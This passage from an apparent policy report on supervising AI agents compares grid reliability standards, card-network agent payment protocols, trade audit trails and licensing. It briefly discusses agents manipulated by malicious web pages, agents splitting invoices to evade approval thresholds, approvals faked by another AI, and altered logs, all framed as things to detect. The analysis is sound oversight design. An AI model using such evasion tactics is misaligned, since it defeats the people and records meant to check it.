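An operator who sheds load harms customers immediately, and if the action succeeds, nobody sees the disaster it prevented. The company may therefore want a manager to decide, but calling one takes time. NERC dealt with this in PER-001, one of the 83 standards that FERC approved in 2007. It required companies to give operators the authority to act in real time, and to show in their written procedures that operators could do so, including by shedding load, without approval from anyone more senior.

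NERC retired PER-001 in 2017 because it considered other standards sufficient. TOP-001 now requires a company that operates part of the grid to act to keep that part reliable, either directly or by instructing others. TOP-001 does not repeat PER-001's language about senior approval, but a company that made its operators wait for a manager could easily break the rule.

The older wording may be the better model for agents. A supervisor who suspects that 500 agents are paying forged invoices should be able to stop them all without persuading a sales director. The firm could put that authority in writing, and an examiner could ask supervisors whether they know they have it. Supervisors would also need protection if they stopped the agents and turned out to be wrong. The task force recommended shielding grid operators from lawsuits and retaliation if they shed load under approved guidelines.

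Giving operators authority to act would not have been enough in Ohio. NERC's old policies already made them responsible for dealing with dangerous overloads, but FirstEnergy's staff did not know about the overloads until very late and had little training for emergencies. NERC also certified operators at the time, but its exams mainly covered basic knowledge.

### What made the change possible, and what agents share

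The blackout gave Congress a reason to act that voters could easily understand. AI agents have caused embarrassing and expensive incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, but nothing comparable to cutting off power to 50 million people. Many failures of supervision would also be hard to see from outside. For example, a thousand firms could each lose a little money to badly supervised agents without anyone connecting the losses.

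Even after the blackout, Congress took two years to pass a law, and it might have taken longer if it had needed to create a regulator from nothing. NERC already had almost four decades of experience, written standards and a network of regional councils. Nothing similar exists for AI agents across all industries. The Frontier Model Forum represents developers, and the firms that use agents have no common technical body. Stockbrokers already have FINRA, so rules for their AI agents could be enforced much sooner.

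Well-run utilities had a strong reason to want rules for careless ones because the grid physically connected them. Overgrown trees along FirstEnergy's power lines, for example, helped to black out New York. Firms that use AI agents share this incentive only in part. If one retailer's agent overpays its suppliers, a competing retailer loses nothing and may even benefit. The incentive is stronger where agents trade in the same market or deal directly with each other, because one firm's mistake can quickly spread to another. Many firms also use models from the same few developers, so one flaw could affect all of them at once. In that case, other firms' care would not protect a firm, and its own supervisors would still have to notice the problem.

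Utilities also had a way to pay for better supervision, because regulators could let them recover the cost from customers. The task force said regulated companies would not spend more on reliability without this, and it recommended that regulators allow it. A firm that uses agents in a competitive market has no guarantee that it can recover the cost. A rule that also bound all its rivals would help, because they would face similar costs and could all raise their prices.

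In 2003 North America had nearly 3,500 utility organizations, more than is often suggested. But only about 140 control areas balanced supply and demand, and 18 reliability coordinators oversaw them, so NERC could concentrate on a manageable number of control rooms. AI is similarly concentrated among the developers of leading models, but the people who supervise agents work for a far larger and more varied group of businesses.

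A self-regulator for agents could reduce that group by registering only firms whose agents move more than a certain amount of money or control important equipment. The 50-megawatt threshold for data centers works this way. Small electricity users can safely stay off NERC's register because none is likely to destabilise the grid alone. It is harder to justify exempting small users of agents, because thousands of them could install the same faulty agent in the same week.

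## How do card networks enforce rules without a statute, and what do they require of agents that pay?

Card networks have rules for every business that takes cards, however small, whereas NERC can leave small electricity users off its register. Visa and Mastercard enforce these rules through contracts with banks. They now use their position to set terms for AI agents that buy things.

### The chain of contracts

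Visa licenses banks, and a shop signs an agreement with one of them, its acquirer, which collects the money from card sales. The shop normally has no contract with Visa, so Visa's published rulebook (Visa, 2024) governs its "financial institution clients", and Visa refers merchants to their agreement with the acquirer for further requirements. If a shop breaks the rules, the network charges the acquirer, which then recovers the money from the shop, often by keeping part of its card takings.

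The acquirer can also drop the shop. It may then have to add the shop to MATCH, Mastercard's list of merchants whose acquirers have ended their agreements. One reason for a listing is failure to meet the card industry's security standard. Listings last five years. Other acquirers check the list before they accept a new merchant, and many refuse anyone on it.

For an online shop, losing card acceptance is therefore much like losing a licence. But a broker that FINRA expels can appeal to the SEC and then to a court, whereas a merchant on MATCH mostly depends on the bank that listed it to correct a mistake.

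### PCI DSS

In the early 2000s each network had its own security programme, so a shop that took several kinds of card faced several sets of rules. The networks combined these rules into PCI DSS in December 2004. Its 12 main requirements cover matters such as encryption, passwords, access to card data and activity logging. In 2006 American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa formed a council to maintain the standard. The council writes the rules, and each network decides how to enforce them.

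Large merchants face closer checks than small ones. Under Visa's programme, a merchant with more than 6 million Visa transactions a year needs an annual assessment by an outside assessor or a qualified internal auditor. Most smaller merchants assess themselves with a questionnaire. In the earlier formula, the chance of detection is therefore low for a small merchant that gives a false answer, unless thieves break in.

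Fining the banks got large merchants to act quickly. In December 2006, Visa announced that it would fine acquirers $5,000 to $25,000 a month if their large merchants had not proved that they complied. By Visa's count, the share of the largest US merchants that had proved compliance rose from 12 percent in early 2006 to 77 percent at the end of 2007.

The council published version 4 of the standard in 2022, and the last of its new requirements took effect on 31 March 2025. One requires companies to use software to review their security logs, because people reading logs by hand miss too much. Version 4 also lets a company replace many of the prescribed controls with its own if it documents them and an assessor tests that they work. Merchants that assess themselves cannot use this option. The presumption of 20 agents per supervisor suggested earlier would give firms a similar choice.

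#### Certified companies that thieves robbed

Many companies pass the annual assessment and then fall out of compliance. Verizon, which assesses companies against PCI DSS, found that the share still meeting every requirement at an interim check rose from about 11 percent in 2013 to 55 percent in 2016, fell to 28 percent in 2019 and rose to 43 percent in 2020. These figures make compliance look worse than it was in one respect, because a company that failed one control out of hundreds counted as non-compliant.

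Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for other businesses, passed its assessment in April 2008. Intruders had entered its corporate network about four months earlier. Soon after the assessment, they reached its payment systems and stole data on about 130 million cards. Visa took Heartland off its list of compliant companies in March 2009 but let it keep processing payments, and restored it to the list within weeks. Cutting off Heartland would have hurt the many thousands of merchants that relied on it, so the networks' strongest threat was less credible against Heartland than against a less important participant.

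Target passed its assessment in September 2013. About two months later, thieves used a refrigeration contractor's login to enter its network and took data on 40 million cards. Target's security software raised alerts but, as at Knight Capital, staff did not act on them in time.

Visa's chief risk officer replied in 2009 that investigators had never found a breached company to be compliant at the time of the breach. That may be true, but it is weak evidence that the standard works, because investigators look hard for violations after a breach and will usually find one among hundreds of controls. The reply also implies that a certificate is little assurance of compliance in the months after the assessor leaves. Human supervision could lapse even faster than a firewall, because a supervisor who was attentive during an inspection can stop reading the next day.

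#### Rules that merchants did not write

Merchants complain that the networks wrote the standard and made others pay for it. In one case, U.S. Bank took about $10,000 from the account of Cisero's, a restaurant in Utah, to cover charges from Visa and Mastercard over a suspected breach. The bank then sued for about $80,000 more. The restaurant denied that a breach had occurred and countersued, arguing that it had never seen or agreed to the rules. In 2016 the National Retail Federation, a trade association, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the council on antitrust grounds.

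The networks answer that merchants can comment on drafts and sit on the council's advisory board, and that banks bear much of the cost when thieves use stolen card numbers. The banks' losses are a fair reason to make merchants protect the data, but they don't justify letting the networks write the rule, set the charge and judge the appeal with no agency above them. If an SRO for agents copied this arrangement, deployers would probably make the same complaint.

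### How an agent proves who it is

Mastercard (2025) launched Agent Pay, its programme for purchases by AI agents, in April 2025, and Visa released its Trusted Agent Protocol that October. Lohe and Allen explain in *Securing agentic commerce* that both identify agents in much the same way. They wrote it for Cloudflare, an internet company that helped develop the schemes and checks agents for merchants.

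The agent's developer registers it with the network, which lists the agent's public key in a directory. The agent signs its requests to a shop's website with the matching private key. The shop, or Cloudflare on its behalf, looks up the public key and checks the signature. Each signature has an expiry time and a number that the agent can use only once, so a thief cannot copy an old request and resend it. A tag shows whether the request is for browsing or paying.

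The networks can use registration to control who may run a shopping agent. Visa requires a provider to become an approved participant, complete certification and register its agent before it can obtain live payment credentials. Adams (2026) reports in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* that Visa and Mastercard are also working with the payments company Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol.

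A signature proves which agent is at the checkout, but not that its user wanted the purchase. In March 2026 Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, to provide that evidence. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) describes it as a tamper-resistant record that links the cardholder's identity, the instructions and the resulting purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed permissions, called mandates, for a similar purpose.

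### Buying shoes with the person present

Visa illustrates its system with a cardholder called Julie. She gives her card details to an agent, verifies her identity with her bank and creates a passkey, a login credential tied to her phone or computer. Visa then issues a token, a substitute card number that only this agent can use.

Julie asks an agent for shoes and chooses a pair from its suggestions. The agent offers to buy them, and she confirms with her passkey. The agent requests payment credentials for that shop and amount, and enters them at the shop's checkout. Visa checks the agent's request against Julie's instruction, and the shop's charge against the agent's request. If the agent tries to spend more than she approved, the payment should fail.

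Approval before action is likely to work here because Julie picked the shoes herself, is spending her own money, and has only one decision to make. An employee who approves hundreds of invoices a day has none of these advantages.

### Buying shoes with the person absent

Now suppose that Julie wants a particular pair for under $120 from either of two shops, whenever the price drops. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out how an agent could buy them while she is asleep:

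1. The agent drafts "open" mandates that state the item, the price limit and the permitted shops. They also contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
2. Julie reads the terms on a "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary software controls rather than a language model, and signs them.
3. The price falls to $110 a few days later. The shop sends the agent a signed checkout listing the goods and the price.
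4. The agent signs "closed" mandates for this checkout and attaches the ones that Julie signed.
5. The company that holds Julie's card details checks the payment against her limits and releases a payment credential.
6. The shop checks the purchase against her limits, and its payment processor checks that the credential is for this checkout.
7. The shop and the processor return signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute along with the mandates.

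AP2 requires ordinary code, not a language model, to do all the checking, because the agent itself might be an attacker, for example if a malicious web page has manipulated it. The market access rule for brokers works on the same principle.

AP2 has weak points. To prevent duplicate purchases, it forbids an agent to present a second open mandate until a shop or payment company has rejected the first. But the agent is responsible for following this rule, and it would be safer if the card company also kept count. AP2 also lets those who check a mandate rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead of the user's own credential, in which case the proof is only as reliable as the provider.

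Software can check only some kinds of instruction. Ecosyste.ms' *Verifiable Intent* notes that machines can enforce the numerical limits in Mastercard's record, while descriptions only provide context. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* gives the example of an agent that may spend up to $500 with travel merchants and passes every check, but books the wrong flight and leaves the customer with a useless ticket.

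### How much approval each scheme requires

| Scheme | Person present | Person absent |
|---|---|---|
| Visa | The cardholder confirms the instruction with a passkey. | The cardholder confirms the instruction beforehand. Visa can approve uses without a passkey. |
| Mastercard | Verifiable Intent records that the cardholder was present and approved the basket. | The agent can buy without asking. The cardholder can cap spending, restrict shops or require approval. |
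| Google's AP2 | The user signs the final checkout. | The user signs the limits beforehand. |

All three schemes make sure that a person set the agent's limits, but they let that person decide how wide the limits are. None of them requires anyone to watch the agent as it works or to review its purchases later.

During 2026 the schemes moved towards purchases with nobody present. AP2's first version focused on purchases with a person present, and version 0.2 added the procedure for absent users. PYMNTS's *Visa Debuts Agentic Program to Help Banks Test AI Payments* describes a Spanish test in which an agent bought a book with no manual input from the customer. By July, according to TinyFish, agents were making live purchases from four European merchants with cards from more than 30 issuers. In September Mastercard introduced a virtual card that a cardholder can give to an agent, which can then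 buy things online without checking with the cardholder each time.

Most shoppers do not yet seem to want AI agents to buy without their approval. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) cites a survey of fashion shoppers in the United States and Britain. Only 7 percent would let an AI assistant buy without approval, even under conditions they had set. Shoppers may therefore keep approving their own purchases even without a rule, because they can see the approval step and their own money is at stake.

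### Who pays when the agent is wrong

Visa changed its rules on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). The rules now expressly cover agents and require identity verification and the use of Visa's tokens. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* found that Mastercard's public transaction rules still did not mention agents in April 2026, so banks had to apply rules meant for other kinds of payment.

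According to TinyFish, Visa's rules make the cardholder responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments* reports that American Express has promised to cover erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network. Mastercard told Sataua that customers would have the same protections as in other card purchases. When she asked who would be responsible for a purchase outside the customer's instructions, the company pointed to Verifiable Intent and did not name anyone.

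US law may not fill the gap. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, protects consumers against unauthorised transfers. FBT Gibbons describes a customer whose agent buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price. The customer gave the agent access, so the law may treat the payment as authorised. Credit cards come under a different rule, and PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that debit and credit cards give shoppers different grounds for a dispute. A New York enforcement attorney on the panel thought AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

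Who bears the loss matters for supervision because that party has a reason to prevent it. American Express now has a financial motive to register only careful agents, much as the nuclear industry's insurer has a motive to care about INPO's scores. If the cardholder bears the loss, the company that built the agent loses only some goodwill, and the cardholder can do little except set tighter limits.

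### Where the networks' power ends

A network can bar an agent from using its cards, but the agent may not need a card. FBT Gibbons points to x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets agents pay in stablecoins, digital tokens that usually track the dollar. These payments settle at once, and the customer has no right to reverse them through a card network. Mastercard has extended Agent Pay to some stablecoin payments between machines, with software-enforced spending limits, but an agent's owner can use another service. Businesses also pay many large invoices by bank transfer, so a card rule would miss many of the payments above $10,000 that the illustrative rule was meant to cover.

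The networks want errors and fraud to be rare enough that people keep using cards, but they also earn more when agents buy more. One payments executive told Sataua that the networks were competing in a "land grab for infrastructure standards". A network that required frequent approvals could lose business to one that did not.

Some agents make no payments, such as those that reject insurance claims or rewrite a company's software. For them, the nearest equivalent to a card network is the model's developer, because many deployers rent their models under contract. A developer could require its customers to supervise their agents and cut off customers that refused. But this would burden its customers, who could move to a rival or run an open-weight model that anyone can download. The card networks avoided much of this problem by adopting a shared standard, PCI DSS, which a shop could not escape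 by switching from Visa to Mastercard.

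## What records would show that agents were supervised?

A signed mandate can show that a shopper authorised a purchase. If a rule also required someone to watch the agent or approve its payments, an examiner would need evidence that this had happened to enforce it, often months later. American stock market regulators have worked for decades on the easier problem of reconstructing who traded what and when.

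### How regulators learned to reconstruct trades

For a long time, regulators sent brokers paper questionnaires called blue sheets, and each broker filled in its own trades. An electronic version replaced the paper in the late 1980s, but regulators still had to ask each firm separately. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes what followed. A 1996 settlement required FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, to build a time-ordered record of orders and trades in Nasdaq shares, which became the Order Audit Trail System (OATS). Several options exchanges had to build a similar system after a settlement in 2000. Combining the systems was slow and error-prone, partly because their records often had no common field to link them.

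A log of agents' actions should include attempts that failed and requests that a supervisor refused, as well as completed actions. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell almost 1,000 points, most of it within minutes, then recovered much of the loss the same afternoon. Staff at the SEC and the futures regulator took nearly five months to publish their full explanation. They traced the crash largely to a fund company whose algorithm sold about $4.1 billion of stock index futures without regard to price or time. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. A list of completed trades would not have included those orders.

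The SEC proposed a single audit trail 20 days after the 2010 crash. In 2012 it adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges and FINRA to build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a system that tracks every order in American shares and listed options from start to finish. The SEC approved their plan in 2016. Their first contractor missed its deadline, and a FINRA subsidiary took over in 2019. The exchanges and FINRA reported the system complete in July 2024. The CAT doesn't cover futures, so it would not contain the sell order that investigators blamed for the crash.

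The CAT works well enough that FINRA shut down OATS in 2021, but it costs far more than planned. In 2016 the SEC estimated running costs of $55.8 million a year. The original 2025 budget was over $248 million, and after cuts, the 2026 budget was about $156 million. The plan had allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system received 154 trillion events in 2024.

The exchanges and FINRA controlled the budget but could pass the cost on to brokers. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out this funding arrangement but left the CAT in place, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). Katten's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model* adds that the court faulted the SEC for not updating its economic analysis. In March 2026 the SEC approved a two-year replacement, under which the exchange or FINRA, the buyer's broker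 and the seller's broker each pay a third of the charge for each trade (FindKnowDo, *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*). The American Securities Association, which represents brokers, and the trading firm Citadel Securities have challenged that order too. *Brief of Senator Tom Cotton and 11 Other Members of Congress* (2026) supports them.

The CAT was also supposed to identify the customer behind each order. The American Securities Association called it "a honeypot of sensitive investor information", and the SEC gradually gave way. It dropped the requirement to collect individuals' Social Security numbers in 2020 and American investors' names, addresses and birth years in 2025. In January 2026 it let the exchanges and FINRA delete the personal data they already held. Regulators still get this information from other sources, including the electronic blue sheets.

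On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 613 and run the CAT itself with money from Congress. Brokers and exchanges would report much the same data as before, according to *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026). The public can comment until 25 January 2027.

### An entry in an agent's log

The CAT's most useful idea for agents is that every firm records the same fields in the same format, so an investigator can link their records. The table shows what a log might contain under the illustrative payment rule, which requires a person to approve any payment above $10,000. The company and the payment are fictional.

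| Field | Sample entry | What an examiner could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and model version | Payables agent 14, model version of 3 November 2026 | Find every action by a version that later proves faulty |
| Deployer | Harbour Lane Stores | Know which firm must answer for the action |
| Instruction | "Pay supplier invoices due this week" | Judge whether the agent kept to its task |
| Tool call | Bank transfer of $18,400 to a packaging supplier, invoice 2291 | Match the entry with the bank's records |
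| Permission used | Existing suppliers only, up to $25,000 | Check that the agent had authority to pay |
| Approver | Employee 0417 | Interview the person and check their workload |
| Time shown | 10:14:05 | Confirm that the request came before the payment |
| Time approved | 10:15:17 | Calculate how long the approver took |
| Outcome | Bank accepted the transfer at 10:15:19 | Find payments that failed or that somebody later reversed |

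An examiner could use the invoice number to catch an agent that splits a large bill to stay under the threshold. The log should also keep a copy of what the approver saw, since an examiner can't judge an approval without knowing whether the screen showed the invoice or only the amount.

The illustrative rule's other requirements need separate records. A firm would have to record which supervisor was watching which agents at each moment, when the activity feed failed, and when anybody stopped an agent. It would also have to record how it chose the sample for the weekly review of two percent of actions, because otherwise it could pick only the most routine ones.

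If agents at several firms deal with each other, investigators also need the firms' clocks to agree. The SEC's November proposal would require firms to keep most clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time, but would allow a full second for clocks used only for manual orders and certain reports, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Agent logs could use the same division, with the one-second limit for human approvals and the tighter limit for agents' actions, because an agent can do a lot in a second.

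### Existing duties and proposals

The EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that they automatically record events. Developers and deployers must each keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. These duties fall under the postponement that Gardhouse and colleagues describe, so none starts before 2 December 2027. The Act leaves the contents of most logs fairly open, but it sets specific requirements for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the data that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

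The rule for remote identification comes closest to requiring a record of human supervision, but few business agents fall under it. An agent that only pays invoices would probably not count as high-risk. Six months may also be too short a time to keep records, because a firm can take longer to discover that an agent has been overpaying a supplier.

In the United States, FINRA has suggested what AI records brokers might keep, but it has not set a standard format. Two brokers could follow the suggestion and still produce logs that are hard to combine.

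In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues examine three ways to make agents easier to follow: identifiers that show which agent is involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. They also consider agents that no large company hosts. Providers of computing power or online tools might be able to keep some records of these agents.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI systems while they are in use. Commercial technology for 15 of them is already in production, but Ansari warns that this readiness holds only if the deployer cooperates and the user is not too capable. A supervision minimum would need records that are reliable even when the deployer does not cooperate, because uncooperative firms are the most likely to have cut their supervisors.

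### What a click can prove

Even a complete and accurate log shows only that someone using employee 0417's account pressed a button at 10:15:17. That person may have compared the invoice with the order, or may have been talking to a colleague without checking either. The employee could also have told another AI agent to approve the requests, waiting a plausible time before each one.

#### Approval times

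If employee 0417 approves 400 payments in an eight-hour shift without breaks, each payment gets an average of 72 seconds. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, that is enough time to read 288 words, perhaps a short invoice, but not to look up the original order as well.

The average can also hide very quick approvals. If the employee approved 380 payments in two seconds each, that would take less than 13 minutes. The employee could spend the rest of the shift on the other 20, or leave those requests open during lunch, and the average would still be 72 seconds. An examiner therefore needs the time spent on each request. The clock should start when the screen shows that request by itself, because a supervisor who opened 50 at once would appear to spend a long time on the last few.

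Very short review times are strong evidence of inattention. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reported that the health insurer's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna defended the process as a simple way to speed up payment for common, low-cost procedures. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors must have relied on the software's sorting, whether or not the sorting was good. Long review times are much weaker evidence of attention, because a firm that knew the regulator's threshold could meet it by adding a delay to the approval button.

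#### Refusal rates

A supervisor who never refuses anything looks careless, but the agent may simply have made no mistakes. If one payment in 200 is wrong, a perfect supervisor would refuse two of the 400 on an average day. On about one day in seven there would be nothing to refuse:

chance of no wrong payments in 400 = 0.995^400 ≈ 13 percent

Over a five-day week, with 2,000 payments, the chance of no refusals falls below one in 20,000. A month without refusals would therefore be very suspicious, provided the examiner knows roughly how often the agent is wrong. That error rate is hard to measure, because the people responsible for finding errors may be missing them, and it changes whenever the firm updates the model. Requiring a certain refusal rate would do more harm than good, since supervisors could meet it by rejecting a few harmless payments at random.

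#### Planted test cases

A firm can measure a supervisor's attention more directly by adding fake requests that a careful person should refuse, such as an invoice with an altered bank account number. The system blocks the payment even if the supervisor approves it. Airports already test security screeners this way, with software that inserts images of guns and bombs into X-rays of real bags.

Suppose the firm plants 20 fake payments a week among 2,000 payments, and a supervisor must catch at least 15. Someone who approves everything fails in the first week. Someone who catches half of all bad payments has about a 2 percent chance of passing in a given week, while someone who catches 90 percent passes about 99 percent of the time. The test adds only 1 percent to the supervisor's work.

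Tests with planted fakes can still overstate how well supervisors catch bad payments. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one in a hundred did. Frequent fakes may therefore keep supervisors more alert than they would be if they rarely saw a bad payment. This is a reason to run the tests all year, since a firm that planted fakes only before an examination would score well but supervise poorly the rest of the year.

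Planted cases also cover only the mistakes that their designer thought of. A supervisor who is good at spotting altered account numbers may miss an agent that pays for goods nobody ordered. A firm that writes its own tests has a reason to make them easy, so the SRO should supply at least some of them and change them often. A firm can test supervisors who watch agents without approving each action by simulating an agent that starts to misbehave and recording how long the supervisor takes to stop it.

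Approval times are easy to collect, so an examiner could use them to choose which supervisors to investigate. Test cases with planted errors are better evidence for a penalty because they show whether the supervisor caught the error.

### Altered and missing entries

A firm that faces a fine has a reason to edit its log. One common protection is to give each entry a fingerprint, a short code that a program calculates from the entry and from the fingerprint before it:

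fingerprint of entry 2 = hash(entry 2 + fingerprint of entry 1)

If someone changes entry 1, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. The firm could recalculate all the fingerprints, so it would also have to send the latest one to the SRO every day. The SRO could then detect changes to past entries without holding the log itself. American brokers already have a similar duty to keep electronic records either in a form that nobody can alter or with an audit trail from which an examiner can recreate the original.

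Fingerprints can't reveal an entry that was false from the start or one that the firm never made. An examiner needs somebody else's records to find those. The examiner could, for example, compare the log with a bank's list of payments to find any transfer above $10,000 that had no logged approval. Ansari also points out that a deployer might lie about which model it runs. If the deployer rents the model, the examiner can check the developer's records, but no outside party has such records when a firm runs an open-weight model on its own computers.

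### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

A full agent log would contain customers' names, suppliers' prices and instructions the firm spent months refining. It would also record, to the second, how fast each supervisor works, and an employer could use that data to push supervisors to approve faster. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests raises more serious privacy problems than monitoring the training of a model.

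The CAT's history is a reason not to collect all of this in one place. Firms could keep their own logs in a standard format and send the SRO only fingerprints and summary figures. The SRO would ask for full entries during an examination or after an incident, much as regulators use the electronic blue sheets to find a name. Its staff would have to be strictly barred from sharing what they read, since the members who fund the SRO compete with each other. Investigations of failures involving hundreds of firms would be slower, because investigators would have to collect the logs one by one, although a common format and shared identifiers would save them much of the work that delayed the flash crash inquiry.

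Leaving the logs with firms would also be cheap. In the earlier example, a firm's 1,000 agents take a million unapproved actions a week. At two kilobytes per entry, three years of logs would take up about 312 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Copies of every screen and document would take hundreds of times more space, so a rule might require them only for actions that a person approved or reviewed.

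If the SRO did need a central database, the lawsuits over the CAT suggest that whoever sets the database's budget should not be able to make others pay all of it. The SEC's proposal to use public money would end the dispute between exchanges and brokers over how to split the cost, but Congress could then weaken the audit trail by cutting its funding.

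## Should the people who supervise agents be licensed?

Planted errors can test whether a supervisor catches bad payments, but only after the firm has put that person in the job. A licence would require people to pass a test beforehand, and the body that issued it could revoke it. Stockbrokers and power grid operators already work under such systems.

### Stockbrokers and their managers

FINRA registers representatives, who sell or trade securities, and principals, who manage and supervise. FINRA's *Qualification Exams* lists dozens of exams, and a new stockbroker takes two of them. The Securities Industry Essentials exam has 75 questions on how the industry works, and the Series 7 has 125 on the broker's job. A general principal normally qualifies as a representative first and then takes the Series 24, which has 150 questions and lasts three hours and 45 minutes.

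FINRA's *1220. Registration Categories* also requires some back-office staff to register. A manager who approves work that pays out funds, for example, must register as an operations professional. They must pass an exam unless they already hold certain other registrations, and they can do the job for up to 120 days while they prepare. This role is probably the closest existing match for someone who approves an AI agent's payments. The rule covers approving "work, including work of other persons", which seems broad enough to include an agent's work.

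Registered people must also continue their training. FINRA (2026) reminded them to finish this year's assigned courses by 31 December. If they miss the deadline, their registration automatically becomes inactive, and they cannot do work that requires it until they complete the courses. Firms must review their own training needs every year and train supervisors if the review shows they need it.

Anyone can look up a broker's exams, past employers, customer disputes and punishments on FINRA's free BrokerCheck website. Being barred by FINRA from working for its members ends a person's career in the business.

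### People who design trading algorithms

A trader who helped design an algorithm always had to register, but the programmer who built it might not. FINRA worried that some of these programmers knew too little about the rules their software had to follow. In April 2016 the SEC approved a change that requires people to register as securities traders if they are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying a trading algorithm, or if they direct that work day to day. Junior programmers on the team are exempt.

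Even if a firm uses an off-the-shelf algorithm, the person who monitors its performance must register (SEC, 2016).

Algorithm designers take the same exam as other traders. According to FINRA's *Series 57*, 41 of the 50 questions are about trading, and the other nine cover records, trade reporting and settlement. The exam usefully tests whether people know securities rules, but it would have done little to prevent the Knight Capital disaster. The technician who missed one of Knight's eight servers would probably not have had to take it.

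The rule also fits AI agents awkwardly. FINRA generally treats a modification as significant if it changes the algorithm's code in a way that affects the trading strategy. An agent's strategy can change when someone rewrites its plain-English instructions or the developer updates the model, and it is unclear whether either would count as significant. Robinhood's customers write such instructions for their own agents without taking any exam, because they don't work for a broker.

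### Grid operators

NERC standard PER-003 requires companies to staff their control rooms with NERC-certified operators. Trainees can do the job only while a certified operator watches them. Candidates must pass an exam specific to their role, and the certificate lasts three years. To renew it, operators have had to complete 140 to 200 hours of approved training, including at least 30 hours of simulations or exercises.

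NERC added the training hours after the 2003 blackout, when FirstEnergy's operators had little training for emergencies.

NERC can revoke the certificate of an operator who cheats on the exam or is grossly negligent. Its fines go to the company.

### What a licence adds to a duty on the firm

A licensing exam sets a minimum standard of competence that firms do not control. If a regulator only told firms to use competent supervisors, each firm would judge its own staff, and a firm that wanted to save money would approve unqualified ones.

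A licence also gives the supervisor something to lose. Suppose a licensed supervisor earns $69,000 a year and could earn $60,000 in other work. Losing the licence ten years before retirement would cost them $90,000. If an examiner has a 5 percent chance of catching a supervisor who approves payments unread, the expected loss is $4,500, which is probably more than a manager would offer as a bonus for working faster. In the two-firm example, the regulator had the same 5 percent chance of catching a firm and needed a fine of more than $60 million to deter it. A much smaller penalty can deter an employee because the firm keeps most of what the cheating saves.

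Finally, a licence can help a supervisor refuse an order. If a manager says to clear 300 waiting payments before lunch, a licensed supervisor can answer that doing so could end their career. If the manager fires them, they can take the licence to another employer. Grid operators have explicit authority to act in an emergency, but a supervisor who needs the income may not use such authority without the prospect of another job.

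All of this depends on the licensed job paying more than the alternatives. Economists usually count that extra pay as a cost of licensing.

### Does licensing raise quality or keep people out?

*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) estimated the effects of licensing by comparing the same occupation in states where different shares of its workers hold licences, adjusting for general differences between states and between occupations. Moving an occupation from entirely unlicensed to entirely licensed raised wages by 15 percent and cut employment by 29 percent. Customers valued the licensed work more, but the extra value covered only 80 percent of the increase in price. Licensing reduced the occupation's total value to workers and customers by about 12 percent.

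Kleiner and Soltas's estimate applies to occupations that some states license and others don't, such as dental assistants and opticians. It measures benefits by what customers will pay, so it leaves out harm to anyone else. They mention harm to passers-by at a building site as a possible reason to license construction workers. By that reasoning, the case for licensing is stronger for supervisors of agents that reject insurance claims or trade in markets that other people use than for supervisors of agents that pay their own firm's bills.

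Studies of everyday services have mostly found little benefit from licensing. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) examined an online platform for home improvement and found that stricter state licensing was associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with more satisfied customers. *Occupational Licensing of Uber Drivers* (Hall, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) used the fact that Uber assigns drivers largely by distance, so which passengers get a licensed driver is close to random. It compared trips in New York City and New Jersey, and trips in Houston before and after deregulation, and found no consistent evidence that licensing made trips better.

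But customers on both platforms can rate the worker after each job, which partly substitutes for a licence, whereas nobody rates the supervisor of a payment agent.

The evidence for licensing is more favourable where mistakes are serious and hard for customers to judge. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compared American states and cities that began to license midwives at different dates between 1900 and 1940, and found that licensing reduced deaths among mothers by 7 to 8 percent. *Occupational Licensing and Labor Market Mobility* (2024) found that letting experienced lawyers skip a new state's bar exam raised the number who obtained a licence there by 38 percent. The additional lawyers faced more professional discipline, so the exam had been keeping out some weaker candidates, though presumably many good ones too.

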